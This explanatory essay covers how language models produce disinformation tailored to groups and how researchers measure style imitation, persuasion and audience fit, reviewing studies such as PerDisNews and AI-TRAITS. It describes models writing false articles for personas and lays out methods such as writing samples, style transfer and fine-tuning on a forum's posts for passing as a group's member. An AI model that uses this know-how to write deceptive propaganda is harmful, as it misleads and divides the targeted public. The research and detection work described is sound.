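# Disinformation Tailored to Groups by Imitating How They Write: Generation, Persuasion, Detection and Countermeasures

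## What tailored disinformation is

Disinformation is false or misleading content spread to deceive. Misinformation is a broader term for false content, whatever the intent behind it. Tailored disinformation is disinformation adapted to a chosen audience. Propagandists did this by hand long before computers. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can now reword one story for dozens of audiences in minutes, using each audience's worries, references and turns of phrase. Researchers disagree about how much harm this does. They also use "personalisation" for several different changes to a message, which are easiest to tell apart when the message is true.

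Suppose that from 1 March a town library will stay open until 9 p.m. on Tuesdays and Thursdays. For teenagers it might post this:

> Library's open till 9 Tues + Thurs from 1 March. Free wifi, big tables, nobody's little brother. Exams are coming.

And for retired readers it might print a leaflet:

> From 1 March the library will remain open until nine o'clock on Tuesday and Thursday evenings. The day's newspapers and the large-print novels are on the ground floor, and our staff will gladly help you find a seat.

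The central claim, that the library has new hours, is the same in both versions. The wifi and the large-print novels are further claims, which we assume are also true. The versions differ in topic, since one is about revising for exams and the other about a comfortable evening with a newspaper. They also differ in style, which includes word choice, sentence length, punctuation and tone. Topic and style tend to change together, but they don't have to. "Pupils preparing for examinations may wish to note that the library will remain open until nine o'clock" has the teenagers' topic in the leaflet's style, and probably few teenagers would read it to the end.

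Whether a message is false depends on what it claims, not how it is worded. If the library closed at six, both versions would be false, and the same timetable could be used to refute both, even though they share few words.

### Three levels of tailoring

The usual definition of personalisation comes from *Personalization* (Blom, 2000), a short taxonomy written with software in mind. It defines personalisation as a process that changes a system's functions, interface, information content or distinctiveness "to increase its personal relevance to an individual". Two of the main studies of tailored disinformation use this definition: *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation* (Zugecova, Macko and colleagues, 2024) and *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (Macko, 2026). It fits them only loosely, because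 it doesn't separate topic from style and it refers to an individual, while both studies apply it to whole groups.

Group tailoring fits a message to a demographic or political group, as the library's leaflet does. Zugecova and colleagues used seven groups, including students, rural residents and European conservatives. *A Multilingual, Large-Scale Study of the Interplay between LLM Safeguards* (Leite, Arora and colleagues, 2025) built its groups from personas, which are short descriptions of the intended reader that combine a country, a generation and a political orientation. Platform tailoring fits a message to the habits of one social network, for example by cutting the leaflet down to a post for X. Individual tailoring fits a message to one person, as when a librarian writes to a regular borrower and mentions the crime novels that borrower likes.

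Zugecova and colleagues call disinformation personalised when it appeals to a group's concerns and emotions, which is mostly a matter of topic. Macko defines platform tailoring by style and length. By these definitions, a text can count as well tailored to pensioners without sounding like anything a pensioner would write. Writing *like* a group is a different skill from writing *for* it, and requires style imitation, which means producing new text that copies the habits found in samples of a group's or a person's writing.

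Imitating a group's style can also help disguise who is writing. An influence operation is an organised effort to sway a public while hiding who is behind it, and many use fake accounts posing as ordinary citizens. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) point out in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* that investigators have exposed some operations because an account used slang that a real member of the community would not have used.

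### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The model learns these probabilities in training from an enormous amount of human writing, so they reflect style as well as content. For example, after "Library's open till 9 Tues +", "Thurs" is much more likely than "Thursday evenings".

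A prompt is the text a user gives a model at the start. Writing one for early models took some skill, because a model by default just continues the text. Goldstein and colleagues give the example of a user who types "What is 15 times 37?" and hopes for 555. The model could just as plausibly continue with another arithmetic question, since the first could come from a list of exam questions. Developers have since trained their models to follow instructions, so a plain request usually works.

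That extra training is a form of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a small, chosen set of texts so that its probabilities shift towards them. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, tried it on OpenAI's GPT models. Breaking Defense's *Researchers Warn Of 'Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale* (2021) quotes one of them, Andrew Lohn, as saying that a small dataset and half an hour of training had turned GPT into a New York Times writer. Anyone who wants text in a particular style can therefore describe the style in a prompt or train the model on examples of it.

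### From hand-written variants to generated ones

Political parties have long sorted voters into segments and tailored messages to each (*Political micro-targeting*, 2017). In online microtargeting, campaigns also monitor what people do online and use the data to choose which advertisements they see (*Online Political Microtargeting*, 2018). The practice became notorious after the firm Cambridge Analytica scraped data from 50 million Facebook users to target political advertising in 2016 (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, 2024).

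Most of this tailoring was by topic. The communication scientist Tom Dobber studied the practice in the Netherlands, and openresearch.amsterdam gives the example of a nurse who sees a party's promise on healthcare while a teacher sees one on education. Both promises may be true, but voters can still be deceived by what they aren't shown. *Online Political Microtargeting* raises the concern that a party can in this way present itself to each voter as a different one-issue party.

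Campaigns also varied their wording, though not always to tailor it. In early 2012, 190 people across the United States shared fundraising emails from Barack Obama's campaign, and reporters found at least six versions of one appeal. According to ProPublica's *Reverse Engineering Obama's Message Machine* (2012), the campaign tested its emails and tracked results by sender's name, subject line, format and time of day. ProPublica's reporters at first thought another Obama email was targeted by age. They corrected this in *Message Machine Starts Providing Answers*, after the campaign's head of digital analytics told them that the email had gone to random segments of the list. Several wordings of one message may therefore be only an experiment, whether people or machines wrote them.

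People wrote all those versions, which kept the number small. For CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (May 2021), Ben Buchanan and colleagues tested GPT-3, which OpenAI had unveiled in 2020, on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. The task closest to tailoring was "narrative wedging", which means aiming messages at members of a group, often one defined by race or religion, to prompt some action or deepen a division. A person working with GPT-3 could produce credible messages of this kind in minutes. The drafts also contained stereotypes and racist language. That would disqualify the model for most employers, but the researchers thought GPT-3's faults, including its drift towards extreme views, mattered less in disinformation. Buchanan thought the model's real power was its scale. It "lets operators try a bunch of variants", in the words of Axios' *The disinformation threat from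 text-generating AI* (2021).

For three years after that, researchers studying machine-written disinformation mostly did not consider its audience. Leite and colleagues list seven datasets of such text from 2023 and 2024, none of it tailored to anyone. Some studies did examine tailoring. Haiduchyk, Shevtsov and Bergmanis-Korāts simulated a campaign for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, and reported in *AI in Precision Persuasion* (2024) that even limited data about an audience was enough to write messages for a narrow segment of it. Other researchers tested tailored headlines. Systematic study of whole articles began in December 2024, when Zugecova and colleagues released PerDisNews, a collection of English news articles generated by six models. Leite and colleagues followed in October 2025 with AI-TRAITS, which contains about 1.6 million texts in four languages.

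### Capability, effect and delivery

Public debate about tailored disinformation tends to conflate three questions. The first is capability, or whether a model can write tailored disinformation, which PerDisNews and AI-TRAITS were built to answer. The second is effect, or whether a tailored message changes more minds than a good untailored message on the same point. The difference between their effects is the gain from tailoring. The third is delivery, or whether the text reaches the people it was written for.

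A yes to one of these questions is little evidence of a yes to the others. Zugecova and colleagues state that they measure a potential for harm, not an actual threat. In 2024, Summerfield and colleagues accepted that models write persuasive political messages, but found no significant gain from targeting in the three studies that had measured it.

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier make the best-known sceptical argument, which is mainly about delivery. They argue that a better language model does not change the advertising systems, accounts and followers that carry a message to a chosen person. Reaching people was the expensive part before, and it still is. They also see no shortage for the model to fill, because misinformation is already abundant and free. The average internet user consumes very little of it, and a small, very active minority accounts for most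 of the consumption. They add that language models hold no direct information about the users a propagandist wants to reach, which limits how personal the text can be. They concede that a model might improve messages that someone is already targeting, and that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive media.

Kapoor and Narayanan make the same case more bluntly in *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* (2023), arguing that AI lowers costs for bad actors but gives them no new capabilities. Simon and Altay returned to the subject after the 2024 elections in *Don't Panic Yet* (2025) and concluded that the predicted wave of AI manipulation had not come. Reaching people is expensive. Online campaign advertising on Google and Meta alone cost $1.35 billion in the 2024 US presidential race, according to a figure they cite.

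Even the CSET researchers who warned about GPT-3 partly agree. They recommended targeting the fake accounts that spread the messages rather than trying to establish who or what wrote them.

The reply to the sceptics is that a large enough fall in cost changes who can take part, as Goldstein and colleagues had argued some months earlier. They observe that a website could already send different visitors to different articles, but no human staff could write a separate article for every combination of age, region and politics, whereas a model can. As costs fall, they expect more actors to find such campaigns worth running, including some who know little of the language or culture they are writing for.

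How large is the saving? Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, worked it out from reported wages and quotas at Russian propaganda outfits. Writers earned between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour and turned out 5 to 25 short posts in that time, which gives an average of about $0.44 a post. A model's draft cost between $0.0006 and $0.024 at 2023 prices. Most operators would still want a person to check the drafts, so the comparison that matters is

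$$\left(\frac{w}{\alpha L} + c\right)\frac{1}{p} < \frac{w}{L}$$

where *w* is the hourly wage, *L* the number of posts a person writes in an hour, *α* how many times faster that person can check a draft than write a post, *c* the price of a draft and *p* the share of drafts that are usable. Since *c* is tiny, this comes down to *α* > 1/*p*. Someone who checks drafts four times as fast as they write breaks even when one draft in four is usable, and a quarter is also roughly the threshold that Musser's simulations gave.

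Assuming three in four drafts are usable, Musser estimates an average saving of $3 million over a campaign of 10 million posts, or 30 cents a post. At that rate, an operator who wanted a single post in 150 versions, one for each persona in AI-TRAITS, would save about $45, which is unlikely to attract new propagandists. For short posts, the reply to the sceptics is therefore weak unless volumes are very large. It is stronger for long articles, which take a person hours to write, and for operators who would otherwise have to hire someone with insider knowledge of the audience. But *p*, the share of usable drafts, may well fall in those cases. Musser warned that models might still struggle with the conventions of small, specific communities, and a draft that sounds wrong to its readers is not usable. He also grants the sceptics' main premise, that maintaining a network of fake accounts often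 costs more than writing for it.

The delivery argument is probably strongest against the fear that everyone will soon receive lies tailored to them, because that would require data on each person and a way to reach them. It is weaker for groups that already gather in one place. An operator targeting a single forum needs an account there, not an advertising system, and the main difficulty is then to avoid sounding like an outsider.

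Delivery is also becoming easier to automate. In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier called the idea of chatbots that befriend people at scale and then feed them misinformation "entirely speculative". NATO StratCom COE's *Beyond Spam Bots* has since described AI-run accounts that adopt personas and join real conversations. It concluded from tests of eight leading models that anyone could build such a system with commercially available technology. The tests did not measure how many people would listen to the accounts.

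## How a group's way of writing is measured and given to a model

To pass as a member of a forum, a person has to write the way its members do, which people learn by reading the forum for a while. A language model needs a description of the members or some of their posts. Researchers need a way to measure style to check whether the imitation worked.

### Counting words

The simplest measures are counts. In the library example, the teenagers' post has three sentences with an average of six words each, and the retired readers' leaflet has two with an average of 19. Five of the leaflet's 38 words are articles ("the" or "a"), while the post has no articles.

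Function words are the small grammatical words that hold a sentence together, such as articles, pronouns and prepositions. They are useful for measuring style because they appear whatever the topic, and people choose them mostly without thinking. Nouns depend much more on the topic.

The usual tool for counting words by category is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC). *The Psychological Meaning of Words* (Tausczik and Pennebaker, 2010) describes it as a transparent program whose categories are psychologically meaningful. LIWC looks up each word in a dictionary and reports what percentage of the text falls into each category, so anyone can check which words produced a number. But the dictionary ignores context, so LIWC counts "sick" the same way whether a teenager is praising a song or describing an illness.

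Counts like these identify individual writers far better than chance. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) combined LIWC's categories with WritePrints, a set of features that describe vocabulary and sentence structure. Given only these numbers, a program picked the right author from 50 to 150 candidates for 34% to 46% of texts, while guessing would succeed at most 2% of the time. Some of this accuracy probably comes from topic rather than style, because LIWC also counts words about subjects such as work and money.

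### The language style matching score

Language style matching turns the counts into a score for how alike two texts are. For one category of function words, the score is

$$1 - \frac{|p_1 - p_2|}{p_1 + p_2 + 0.0001}$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the percentages of each text's words that belong to the category. The 0.0001 prevents a division by zero when neither text contains any.

Suppose personal pronouns make up 12% of the words an audience writes and 4% of a draft. The difference is 8 and the sum is 16, so the score is 1 − 8/16 = 0.50. If a revision raises the draft's share to 10%, the score rises to 1 − 2/22 = 0.91.

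The overall score is the plain average over all categories. *Language Style Matching in Large Language Models* (Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau, 2025) uses eight: personal pronouns, impersonal pronouns, articles, prepositions, conjunctions, auxiliary verbs, adverbs and negations. It quotes typical ranges from LIWC's developers of 0.83 to 0.94 for two people in conversation and 0.75 to 0.88 for other pairs of texts. A score of 0.75 is therefore at the bottom of the ordinary range, though it may sound like a close match.

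The score is unreliable for short texts, as Durandard and colleagues warn. The teenagers' post contains no articles, so its article score against the leaflet is 0. If the post began "The library's open" instead of "Library's open", that score would rise to 0.55.

Plain averaging also gives rare categories as much weight as common ones. Negations that make up 1% of one text and 2% of the other score 0.67, while prepositions that make up 12% and 13% score 0.96, although the gap is one percentage point in both cases.

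A more serious problem for anyone imitating a group is that the score doesn't distinguish between words in the same category. "We" and "they" are both personal pronouns, so a draft that uses "they" wherever the forum's regulars use "we" can match their writing perfectly on this measure, even though the regulars would quickly recognize the writer as an outsider.

The score also doesn't measure formality. *Exploring Linguistic Style Matching in Online Communities* (Ananthasubramaniam, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured it separately with a trained classifier. In 2.3 million Reddit conversations, people adjusted both their function words and their formality to the comment they were answering. Across 1,000 random samples of those conversations, the amounts of adjustment in the two had almost no correlation (−0.002). Random samples differ mostly by chance, so this is a weaker test than it looks.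 Still, a sentence can easily have the right share of articles and be far too formal for its readers.

Researchers designed the score for conversations between two people. With an audience, *p*₁ has to be an average across its members. If personal pronouns make up 6% of the words written by half the members of a forum and 18% of those written by the other half, the average is 12%, which doesn't match how any member writes.

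### Style embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text. The numbers are coordinates in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Developers train style embeddings on many texts by known writers, so that texts by the same writer end up close together. The network learns which features to use from these texts, instead of using features people chose in advance.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine distance, which for two embeddings *u* and *v* is

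$$1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

It is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge.

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, compared six style embeddings on Amazon reviews of about 700 words by 2,144 people. Each person's reviews were all of different kinds of product, so a shared topic could not explain why their embeddings were close. With the best embedding, which its developers had trained on Reddit posts, the average distance was 0.20 between two reviews by the same person and 0.37 between reviews by different people. A random pair of reviews by different people was farther apart than a random pair by the same person 96% of the time, compared with 88% for the weakest embedding.

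Embeddings are therefore good at recognising a writer, at least from a text of that length. But they give little help to someone revising a draft, because a distance of 0.35 doesn't show what to change, whereas a measure such as pronoun frequency can show that the draft has too few pronouns. They also learn to separate individuals rather than to describe a group. Averaging the embeddings of a forum's posts gives a single point for the forum, but its members may be scattered all around that point.

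### Guessing who belongs to a group

Measuring a group's style requires texts by its members. Sometimes membership is obvious, since nearly everyone who posts in a forum for allotment holders has an allotment or wants one. Age, politics and personality are harder to determine, and someone usually has to guess them from what people write.

The standard test for personality is *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2023). Peters and Matz gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the last 200 Facebook updates from each of 1,000 users and asked for scores on the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The scores had an average correlation of 0.29 with the users' own questionnaire answers, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This means they accounted for about 8% of the differences between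 people (0.29 squared). Twenty updates per user were enough to reach much of this accuracy.

That is poor for judging one person, but the user's friends don't do much better. Facebook friends of 68 of the users had filled in a short questionnaire about them, and the friends' answers correlated with the users' own at 0.30.

Somewhat newer models did no better. Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro two years of posts by 1,214 Italian Facebook users. Even when averaged over both models and both years, the models' ratings correlated with the users' questionnaire answers at only 0.18 to 0.31, while the two models' ratings correlated with each other at 0.58 to 0.83. It seems more likely that the models share stereotypes about what, say, an agreeable person posts than that the questionnaire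 was at fault. It had only two questions per trait, but Peters and Matz got similar correlations with a questionnaire of 100 questions.

According to *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, researchers have had better results inferring personality from interview transcripts than from social media posts. However, an operator targeting strangers will rarely have interview transcripts.

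Politics is easier to guess than personality. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, asked GPT-4o whether the writers of posts on Debate.org and Reddit were Republicans or Democrats. They report F1, which penalises both false alarms and misses; random guessing would score 0.5 here. GPT-4o scored 0.65 on Debate.org and 0.62 on Reddit from a single text. When the researchers combined each person's texts and kept only the guesses the model was most confident about, the Reddit score rose to 0.80, even without texts from political forums. Posts about religion, science and health revealed more about their writers' politics than posts about sport or music.

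The 0.80 probably overstates how well the method works, because the researchers picked Reddit users whose comments were consistently popular in r/Conservative or r/democrats, which selects for committed partisans. On Debate.org, where users had stated their party, the same method scored 0.69 on non-political topics.

A model that guesses a writer's age from a text can mistake a formal young writer for an adult. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) showed six models three handwritten exam answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?", by students aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal and cautious. When asked to match the three ages to the answers, Claude Fable 5 attributed the 17-year-old's answer to an adult in 8% of trials, GPT-5.6 Sol in half and DeepSeek V4 in 90%. All six models did badly when they had no list of ages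 to choose from. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave an age within three years of the correct one, or a range that included it, only a third of the time.

Several of the models took formal writing as a sign of age. The three answers were chosen because they run against the stereotype, so they can't show how often models make this mistake. Lee draws on the linguist Jack Grieve, who argues that writers differ mainly because they write in different registers (the kinds of language suited to different situations) and much less because they belong to different demographic groups. The same teenager writes more formally for a teacher than to friends. If Grieve is right, one can measure how teenagers write on a particular forum, but teenagers may have no common way of writing across situations.

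Some successful guesses have little to do with style. The web-browsing models in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) seem to have judged gender mainly from people's names. A program could also guess age fairly well from topic alone. In 10,000 Twitter posts by people whose ages were known from a survey, news and social issues accounted for 15% of posts by those aged 18 to 24 and 49% of posts by those aged 65 and over (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*).

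Pagan and colleagues also warn that studies built on guessed demographics can become circular. An operator would have the same problem if they collected "teenagers' posts" by letting a model pick the ones that sounded teenage. The collection would leave out writers like the 17-year-old who gave the formal answer, so any style measured from it would exaggerate how distinctive teenagers' writing is.

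Current models don't have to guess about people who write a great deal online, because they already have direct information about them. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, found that Claude Fable 5.2 could name the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users, with no web access and no list of candidates. Simon, Altay and Mercier's 2023 argument that models have no direct information about the people a propagandist wants to reach is therefore no longer true of prolific writers, though it is still mostly true of everyone else. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right author for fewer than 2% of texts by people it reported not knowing at all.

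### Guessing what will convince them

A propagandist would also like to know which argument works on which group. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models can predict this, using old debates from Debate.org, where voters recorded which side they agreed with before and after reading. The researchers gave four models a debate and a voter's traits, such as education, ethnicity, income and party, and asked whether the voter would agree with one side, agree with the other or be undecided afterwards. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. On debates about abortion, gay marriage and the death penalty, GPT-4 was right 44% of the time and human crowdworkers 40%, so the model did about as well as people, but both were only modestly better than guessing.

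The test doesn't quite measure persuasion. Most people who support the death penalty before a debate presumably still support it afterwards, so a model can do fairly well by guessing their politics and ignoring the arguments. GPT-4 was right almost as often (43%) when it guessed voters' opinions *before* the debate.

A fuller profile hardly helped GPT-4 with that second task. When Rescala and colleagues added voters' positions on a long list of political issues, its accuracy stayed between 42% and 45%. A conventional machine-learning program trained on voters' traits and positions reached 55%, so the profiles contained useful information that GPT-4 did not use. The study tested a 2023 version of GPT-4, and current models may do better.

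### Giving the style to a model

Information about a group can go into a model's prompt or its training. The methods below are ordered from the least information to the most. The sample notices are illustrations written for the library example.

The least one can put in a prompt is a group label. The groups in the study by Zugecova and colleagues, such as students or rural residents, are of this kind. The model then falls back on whatever it associates with the label. Given only the word "teenagers", it might write:

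> Hey teens! The library is now open LATE! Grab your squad and study till 9 every Tuesday and Thursday from 1 March!

The hours are right, but the writing sounds like an adult's idea of a teenager. The stereotype problem that affects a model's reading also affects its writing. A label probably works better for a community whose posts the model saw often in training, since Desai and colleagues found that a model's recognition of individual writers depends on how often it saw their work in training. A label would work poorly for a small local forum.

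A fuller description adds circumstances. The personas of Leite and colleagues go some way towards this. Suppose the prompt describes 16-year-olds who have exams in May and share a bedroom with a brother or sister:

> From 1 March the library is open until 9 p.m. on Tuesdays and Thursdays. If it's hard to revise at home, we have big tables and free wifi.

This notice is better, but almost entirely because of its topic. It is still written like any public notice, because the description doesn't show how these teenagers write. A description can also lead the model to invent details. For example, the model might falsely add that the library has silent study rooms, because students revising for exams would like them.

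Describing the style as well seems to add little once the model has examples. Gupta and Ishihara gave six models three reviews by the same person and asked for a new one in that person's style. A longer prompt with explicit advice on style moved the imitations closer to the originals by less than 0.02 at best, compared with a gap of 0.17 between same-writer and different-writer pairs. Grok 4.1 Fast did clearly worse with the longer prompt. That prompt also told the models not to copy, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the advice.

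Samples of writing supply what a description can't. Given a few posts from a students' group chat, a model might write:

> library's open til 9 tues n thurs from 1 march, theres wifi and actual tables

Spelling, punctuation and sentence length vary between writers and are hard to describe in words. Wang and colleagues compared prompts with and without five writing samples from the target writer, using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two smaller models. They then ran the imitated emails through a program trained to recognise 150 email writers. The target writer was among its top five matches for about 28% of emails generated without samples and about 60% of those generated with them. The samples made little difference for news articles, because the right journalist was already in the top five more than 80% of the time without them. The program was probably recognising the articles' subject matter.

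In Wang and colleagues' tests, giving the model ten writing samples instead of two barely changed the results. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made the imitations less recognisable, perhaps because a narrow set of samples shows less of a writer's range.

Models can also copy sentences from the samples instead of imitating their style. Gemini 3 Pro's imitations were the closest to the originals in Gupta and Ishihara's test, but much of that closeness came from copying. In 200 reviews it reproduced some 700 sentences word for word from the samples, while a comparison between the same people's own reviews found only 58 repeated sentences. The embedding distance did not distinguish copying from imitation, so anyone measuring imitation should also check for overlap. Imitating a group also requires choosing whose samples to use. Five of the six models did worse on people whose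 reviews varied more in style, and posts by many different people will usually vary more than posts by one. A model given only a few of those posts may reproduce one member's habit, such as typing in capitals, as if the whole forum shared it.

Rewriting an existing text, which researchers call style transfer, starts from a finished message and changes how it is worded while trying to keep what it claims. It suits an operator who already has a story and wants it in many versions. Here is the retired readers' leaflet, rewritten in the style of the teenagers' post:

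> Open till 9 Tues + Thurs from 1 March. Papers + large-print novels on the ground floor. Can't find a seat? Ask us.

Rewriting a text in a group's style doesn't change its topic, so a text about large-print novels rewritten for teenagers is still about large-print novels. The rewrite also relies on the facts selected for the source, and can lose some of them when the target style is short. If it drops "from 1 March", for example, people may turn up in February and find the doors locked.

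The last method is to fine-tune a model on a community's own texts, so that it reproduces the community's vocabulary and punctuation without samples in the prompt. Wang and colleagues decided against fine-tuning for imitating individuals, because most people can't supply enough text and a separate model for each person costs too much. Both objections are weaker for groups, since a busy forum may have hundreds of thousands of posts and one model serves the whole group.

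But fine-tuning teaches a model what a community says along with how it says it. A model trained on ten years of posts from the town's forum would pick up its jokes and abbreviations. Hundreds of those posts would also give the library's old closing time of six, and the model might well repeat it unless the prompt gave the new hours.

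## How closely the generated text fits its audience

Language models did most of the scoring as well as the writing in both PerDisNews and AI-TRAITS, so the scoring criteria matter a good deal.

### Marking articles out of three

Zugecova and colleagues built PerDisNews in the second half of 2024 with six models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral Nemo, Vicuna 33B and Falcon 40B. They asked each model for news articles based on six false stories documented by fact-checkers, three about health and three about politics. The target audiences were students, parents, seniors, rural residents, urban residents, European conservatives and European liberals. Each request came in three forms: with no audience, with only the group's name, and with a paragraph describing the group. They generated three articles per request, for a total of 2,268.

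The markers scored each article from 0 to 3. For a library notice aimed at students, "From 1 March the library will stay open until 9 p.m. on Tuesdays and Thursdays" would score 0 because it doesn't mention students. Adding "Students welcome" would raise the score to 1. "Students care about the climate, so the library will stay open until 9 p.m." would score 2 because it mentions something students supposedly value, but the link to opening hours makes no sense. "Free wifi and a warm desk until 9 p.m. for anyone revising on a tight budget" would score 3. Like the researchers' definition of personalised disinformation, the scale is almost entirely about topic.

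Apart from Falcon, the models mostly wrote well-tailored articles when they didn't refuse. Describing the group worked better than only naming it. For both health and political stories, the articles fit European conservatives best and students and urban residents worst. One plausible reason is that the description of conservatives consists largely of values, such as tradition and national identity, which can be worked into almost any story. The description of urban residents is mostly about circumstances, such as housing costs and public transport, which are hard to work into a story about vaccines.

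In a side experiment, Zugecova and colleagues tested narrower audiences by combining two groups with a hobby, for example a conservative senior interested in farming. The scores were only slightly higher than for a plain group name, and they varied a lot between profiles.

GPT-4o, Gemma and Llama scored the articles, so half of the models that wrote articles also scored them. To check the models' scores, five of the researchers scored 109 of the articles themselves. The models' average scores correlated with the researchers' averages at 0.76, while the scores of any two researchers correlated at 0.62 on average. Averages are less noisy than individual scores, so this difference doesn't show that the models are better judges than people. Models and researchers agreed on whether an article was tailored at all in 92% of cases, but gave the same rounded score in only 56%.

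The design is also somewhat circular. To write the group descriptions, the researchers asked several language models for each group's most important characteristics and favoured answers that recurred. For the two political groups, they also drew on a published account of conservatism and liberalism. They acknowledge that the results are stereotypes; seniors, for instance, are described as frail, perhaps lonely, and fond of the past. The human raters knew these descriptions when they scored the articles, so a high score shows that an article suits a language model's idea of a senior. No panel of seniors checked whether the articles suited them. The researchers had considered asking members of the groups, but decided that showing people disinformation written for them would be unethical.

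### Fitting 150 personas

AI-TRAITS is about 700 times as large. Leite and colleagues gave eight models 324 false stories and 150 personas, which combined six countries, five generations and five political orientations. The models wrote in English, Russian, Portuguese and Hindi. GPT-4o's share, nearly 200,000 texts, cost only $540. Because the personas cover every combination of attributes, some are implausible. The youngest generation, Generation Alpha, was at most 12 years old, so 30 of the personas are children, including six on the far right.

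Qwen, which was also one of the eight models that generated the texts, then gave each text three yes-or-no labels for whether it reflected the persona's country, generation and politics. The table gives the percentage of texts labelled yes.

| Model | Country | Generation | Politics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 99.4 | 85.3 | 89.3 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 98.7 | 79.0 | 78.5 | 85.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.0 | 51.9 | 75.6 | 71.8 |
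| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.7 | 29.9 | 63.3 | 60.6 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 93.1 | 30.3 | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.6 | 15.3 | 47.8 | 44.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.1 | 16.4 | 36.5 | 43.7 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 63.8 | 22.7 | 36.5 | 41.0 |

Country was the easiest attribute for every model to tailor text to, presumably because one place name is enough. The audience's generation was the hardest for all but GPT-4o. Leite and colleagues suggest that the linguistic signs of a generation are subtler. The three proprietary models performed best, but the open models all had 12 billion parameters or fewer, so model size may explain most of the gap.

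According to the study's summary of findings, Grok and GPT-4o tailored more than 80% of their texts to all three attributes at once. That cannot be true of GPT-4o, because only 78.5% of its texts matched the persona's politics. For Grok, the true figure could be anywhere from 74% to 85%.

GPT-4o's average also varied by language, from 96% in English to 66% in Hindi, while Claude's stayed between 70% and 76% in all four languages.

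How far can one trust Qwen's answers? Leite and colleagues had pairs of fluent speakers label a sample of 424 texts by hand. The labellers started with three levels of tailoring, but they disagreed so often about "moderate" and "high" that the researchers merged the two and kept a plain yes or no. Even then, agreement was low. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

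where *p*ₒ is the share of texts on which two people agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them says yes. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it ranged from 0.10 for Hindi to 0.48 for Portuguese. Kappa can be low even when people usually give the same answer. The Hindi labellers agreed about country in 80% of cases, but they gave one answer so often that chance alone would have produced about 75%, which leaves a kappa of 0.21.

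Qwen matched the final human labels with an F1 of 0.68, which Leite and colleagues call near-human reliability. That description is fair, but it is a low standard because the human labellers barely agreed with each other. Qwen was also least accurate on country (0.63), the attribute on which every model scored best. It may have labelled too many articles as tailored, since the averages in the table come to 62%, while the human labellers counted only 120 of 270 complete articles (44%). This is only a hint, because the two figures cover different samples and may combine the attributes differently. The ranking of the models is probably sound because Qwen judged them all, but I wouldn't rely on the percentages themselves.

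### What the instructions had asked for

Tailoring also raised the average number of named people, places and organisations per text from 1.51 to 2.05. The number of different persuasion techniques that a classifier found, such as loaded language, rose from 3.01 to 4.28.

But besides a persona, the prompt for a tailored text included instructions to be as specific as possible, to mention nationalities explicitly and to use regional, social and cultural references. Those instructions alone would lead a model to name more places, whoever the reader was. Separating their effect from the persona's would require texts generated with the same instructions but no persona, and AI-TRAITS has none.

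The counts also leave out every persona text that Qwen marked as untailored. If Qwen tends to mark a text as tailored when it mentions a place such as Manchester, the remaining texts will contain place names more often than the full set.

The rise in persuasion techniques is harder to dismiss, but some of it may come from the instructions, since classifiers of this kind usually count appeals to national pride as a technique. Counts were highest for India (5.52) and Brazil (5.01) and below 4 for the other four countries. Leite and colleagues compared every country with a single baseline for all four languages. Only the Indian personas used Hindi and only the Brazilian ones used Portuguese, so the classifier may just find more techniques in those languages.

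The word counts are more informative. The researchers used LIWC to compare tailored and untailored English articles, and measured the differences with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Articles for baby boomers had far more words about memory, such as "remember" and "nostalgia" (*d* = 1.02). If the counts follow a bell curve, the average article for boomers had more of these words than about 85% of untailored articles. Articles for Generation Z had more internet slang, such as "lol" (*d* = 0.73), and articles for British readers had more words like "British" (*d* = 0.73).

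The instructions had asked for "British", but not for "lol" or nostalgia, so the models did adapt to generations by themselves. Whether they adapted *correctly* is another matter. Given the library's new hours and a boomer persona, a model of this kind might write:

> Remember when an evening at the library was a treat? From 1 March you can enjoy one again, until 9 p.m. every Tuesday and Thursday.

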